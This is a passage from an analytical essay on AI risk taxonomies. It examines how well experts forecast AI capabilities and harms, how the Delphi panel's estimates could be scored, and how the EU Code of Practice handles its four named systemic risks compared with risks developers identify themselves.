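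AI researchers lack the data to do this well. Empirical Security sees evidence of about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities each month, while the AI Incident Database had recorded just over 750 incidents by 2024. There is also no full catalogue of AI systems in use, so nobody can say what share of them failed.

### Forecasts tied to AI risk categories

Some AI taxonomies have come close to containing forecasts that others could score. Microsoft's red team, for example, checked its earlier predictions about agents against a year of attacks. But a prediction without a probability can't be scored the way an EPSS estimate can.

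The EU's Code of Practice calls for more precise predictions. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers set tiers of increasing danger for each of the Code's four named risks, and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Regulators could check the accuracy of these estimates as new models arrive. But the tiers depend mainly on what a model can do, so even an accurate forecast would be of little help in predicting how much harm follows.

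In the Delphi study, 272 experts estimated the probability of harm for all 24 categories of the MIT taxonomy. Their estimates can't be fully checked until late 2030, so for now the best guide to their reliability is how well experts have forecast AI in the past.

### Experts' record on AI

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

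| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
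| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Todd partly blames uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and one of the tests most relevant to a category of risk, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

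Forecasters who misjudged the technology were often right about its effects. Like Todd, most of them expected that AI would not yet have changed GDP or employment much, and it hasn't. Someone who foresaw the 94% on FrontierMath and expected the economy to change just as fast would have been wrong about the economy.

Harm depends on more than capability. Let $C$ be the event that AI becomes able to carry out a certain kind of bank fraud, $A$ that criminals use it to try, and $F$ that the bank's defences fail. Then

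$$P(\text{harm}) = P(C) \times P(A \mid C) \times P(F \mid A, C)$$

An expert who gave $C$ a probability of 50% and then learns that it has happened should double their estimate of harm. But if the expert's figures for the other two factors are each three times too high, the new estimate will be nine times too high. Those factors depend on criminals, bank budgets and the law, which a machine learning researcher may know little about.

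Forecasts about capability are also easier to learn from than forecasts about harm. A benchmark produces a clear number, often within months, so forecasters can find out where they went wrong. But many harms go unreported, and a warning may lead people to prevent the harm it describes, as OWASP suggested for prompt injection.

Better forecasting tools may help with some of this. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is unclear how their performance declines on other kinds of questions, such as conditional questions about what would happen if a given party won. The two scenarios in the Delphi study were also conditional questions.

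### How to score the Delphi estimates

Anyone could score the panel's answers, because the researchers have published their data. A suitable measure is the ranked probability score, which penalises an expert more the further the outcome is from the levels of harm where they put their points. Let $F_k$ be the total probability that the expert gave to level $k$ or below, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the actual harm was at level $k$ or below, and 0 otherwise. The score is

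$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (F_k - O_k)^2$$

and lower is better. The table compares an expert who gave 20% to "substantial", 60% to "severe" and 20% to "catastrophic" with somebody who gave 20% to every level.

| Actual level of harm by late 2030 | Expert's score | Score for 20% on every level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1.68 | 0.60 |
| Severe | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Catastrophic | 0.68 | 1.20 |

The arithmetic is easy, but the scorers must first agree on which level of harm occurred, and the severity scale makes this difficult. Any of its ten kinds of harm can set the level, so, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges, two experts may have chosen the same level while picturing different harms. One may have expected deaths from a cyberattack and the other financial losses. If only the losses occurred, both would get the same credit, although only the second expected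 the right kind of harm.

Some levels have no clear threshold. Scorers could add up insurance claims, but they would probably argue about whether "global democratic collapse" had happened. No level covers a loss of $50 billion. Scorers would also have to decide how much of each harm came from AI, and whether governments had done enough to count as "pragmatic mitigations". At most one of the two scenarios can come true, so nobody can score the answers for the other.

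Even a clear outcome might not show whether the panel's forecasts were accurate. The panel put 18 risks above 10% under business as usual, which implies that on average about two of them would become catastrophic by late 2030. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, there would still be a 15% chance ($0.9^{18}$) that none did. They are not independent, because one huge cyberattack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". This makes it more likely that either none occur or several occur together. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only modest evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

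The researchers fairly describe the averages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, but governments that use the figures to set priorities need to know how far to trust them. Researchers could follow up with narrower questions whose answers can be checked each year. For example, they could ask experts how much money banks in a given country will report losing to fraud with cloned voices next year. That question is limited to one harm, one source and one date, and researchers could compare the forecasts with a simple guess that next year will be like this one. To test the taxonomy as well as the experts, they would need a second group to forecast the same things without using its categories.

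### The value of a familiar list

A taxonomy could fail all these tests and still be worth having, because it is partly a language, which becomes more useful as more people speak it. If the company, the supplier of its email assistant, its insurer and its regulator all use "privacy" for the same kind of event, they can compare records and write contracts without first arguing about terms. Translating between every pair of the 74 or more existing frameworks would take at least $74 \times 73 / 2 = 2{,}701$ comparisons, while translating each into one common list would take about 74. These benefits come from using the same list, so it doesn't have to be the best one.

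On this view, the list works because it is familiar, so practitioners' endorsement is good evidence that it will help. If 19 of 20 engineers recognise the categories, they will probably use them with little training. A more complete list doesn't prevent anything if nobody adopts it, and changing the categories every year makes it hard to see whether misuse is rising. Defenders of a familiar list can also admit that it has gaps and argue that people who already have words for the common risks can spend their time looking for uncommon ones.

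This is a strong argument for having a standard list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier support for it from Koessler and Schuett, who recommended using taxonomies to reduce blind spots and build a shared understanding, but warned that taxonomies may seem more complete than they are.

The argument depends on people applying the taxonomy consistently and searching thoroughly with it, and endorsement isn't evidence of either. People may recognise the same word but use it differently, as they do with "privacy", so somebody has to check whether the engineers and the insurer put the same cases in the same categories. People may also stop looking for risks once they have worked through the list. The STRIDE students had a well-known method with clear steps, but most teams missed most of the threats on its checklists and didn't seem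 to notice.

### When the list becomes a rule

An omission does more harm once a list determines what companies must check. In a discussion, somebody can raise the missing risk. But if auditors work from the list, every company may leave the same risk unexamined and still be certified as compliant.

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest current example. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows that the first draft had a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The final version names the four risks described earlier, such as loss of control and cyber offence. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests it may shape expectations outside Europe too. METR's *Example Safety and Security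 Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, already draws primarily on the Code.

Developers who sign the Code must also look for other risks, in three steps:

1. They compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They take into account incidents, near misses and information from regulators.
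2. They analyse each risk's nature and sources, such as whether it would be hard to reverse or could arise when AI systems collude.
3. They decide which of these risks are systemic.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives examples for the first step, including risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination and the environment. It also suggests interviewing experts and members of the public, including vulnerable groups. This is much better than asking reviewers whether a finished list is missing anything.

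However, the two kinds of risk don't get equal treatment:

| | The four named risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the risk needs a full assessment | The Code | The developer, after the three steps |
| How the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities | The same, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

A developer that identifies a fifth risk must write scenarios for it, test the model for it and justify accepting whatever risk remains. It can avoid this work by deciding that the risk isn't systemic. The legal definition gives it some room to do so, since a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Employees can lose the ability to write a letter by relying on an ordinary model, so a developer might reasonably exclude that risk even if it affected millions of people.

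There is good reason to treat the four differently, because they are very serious and developers can test for some of them before releasing a model, for example by having it attempt a cyberattack. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that criteria based on capability are a poor fit for risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. A list that favours what developers can measure in a laboratory will tend to neglect harms that depend on how people use the model.

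The Code has some ways to correct this. Developers must report serious incidents whether or not they involve one of the four risks. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports could reveal a risk that no developer had listed, although a gradual loss of skills may never produce an incident to report. The experts who led the drafting also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases.

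Regulators could also check the risks that developers considered and rejected. The Code requires developers to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and to provide them to the EU's AI Office on request. If several developers rejected the same risk, the office could ask people outside those companies whether that risk belongs on the list.
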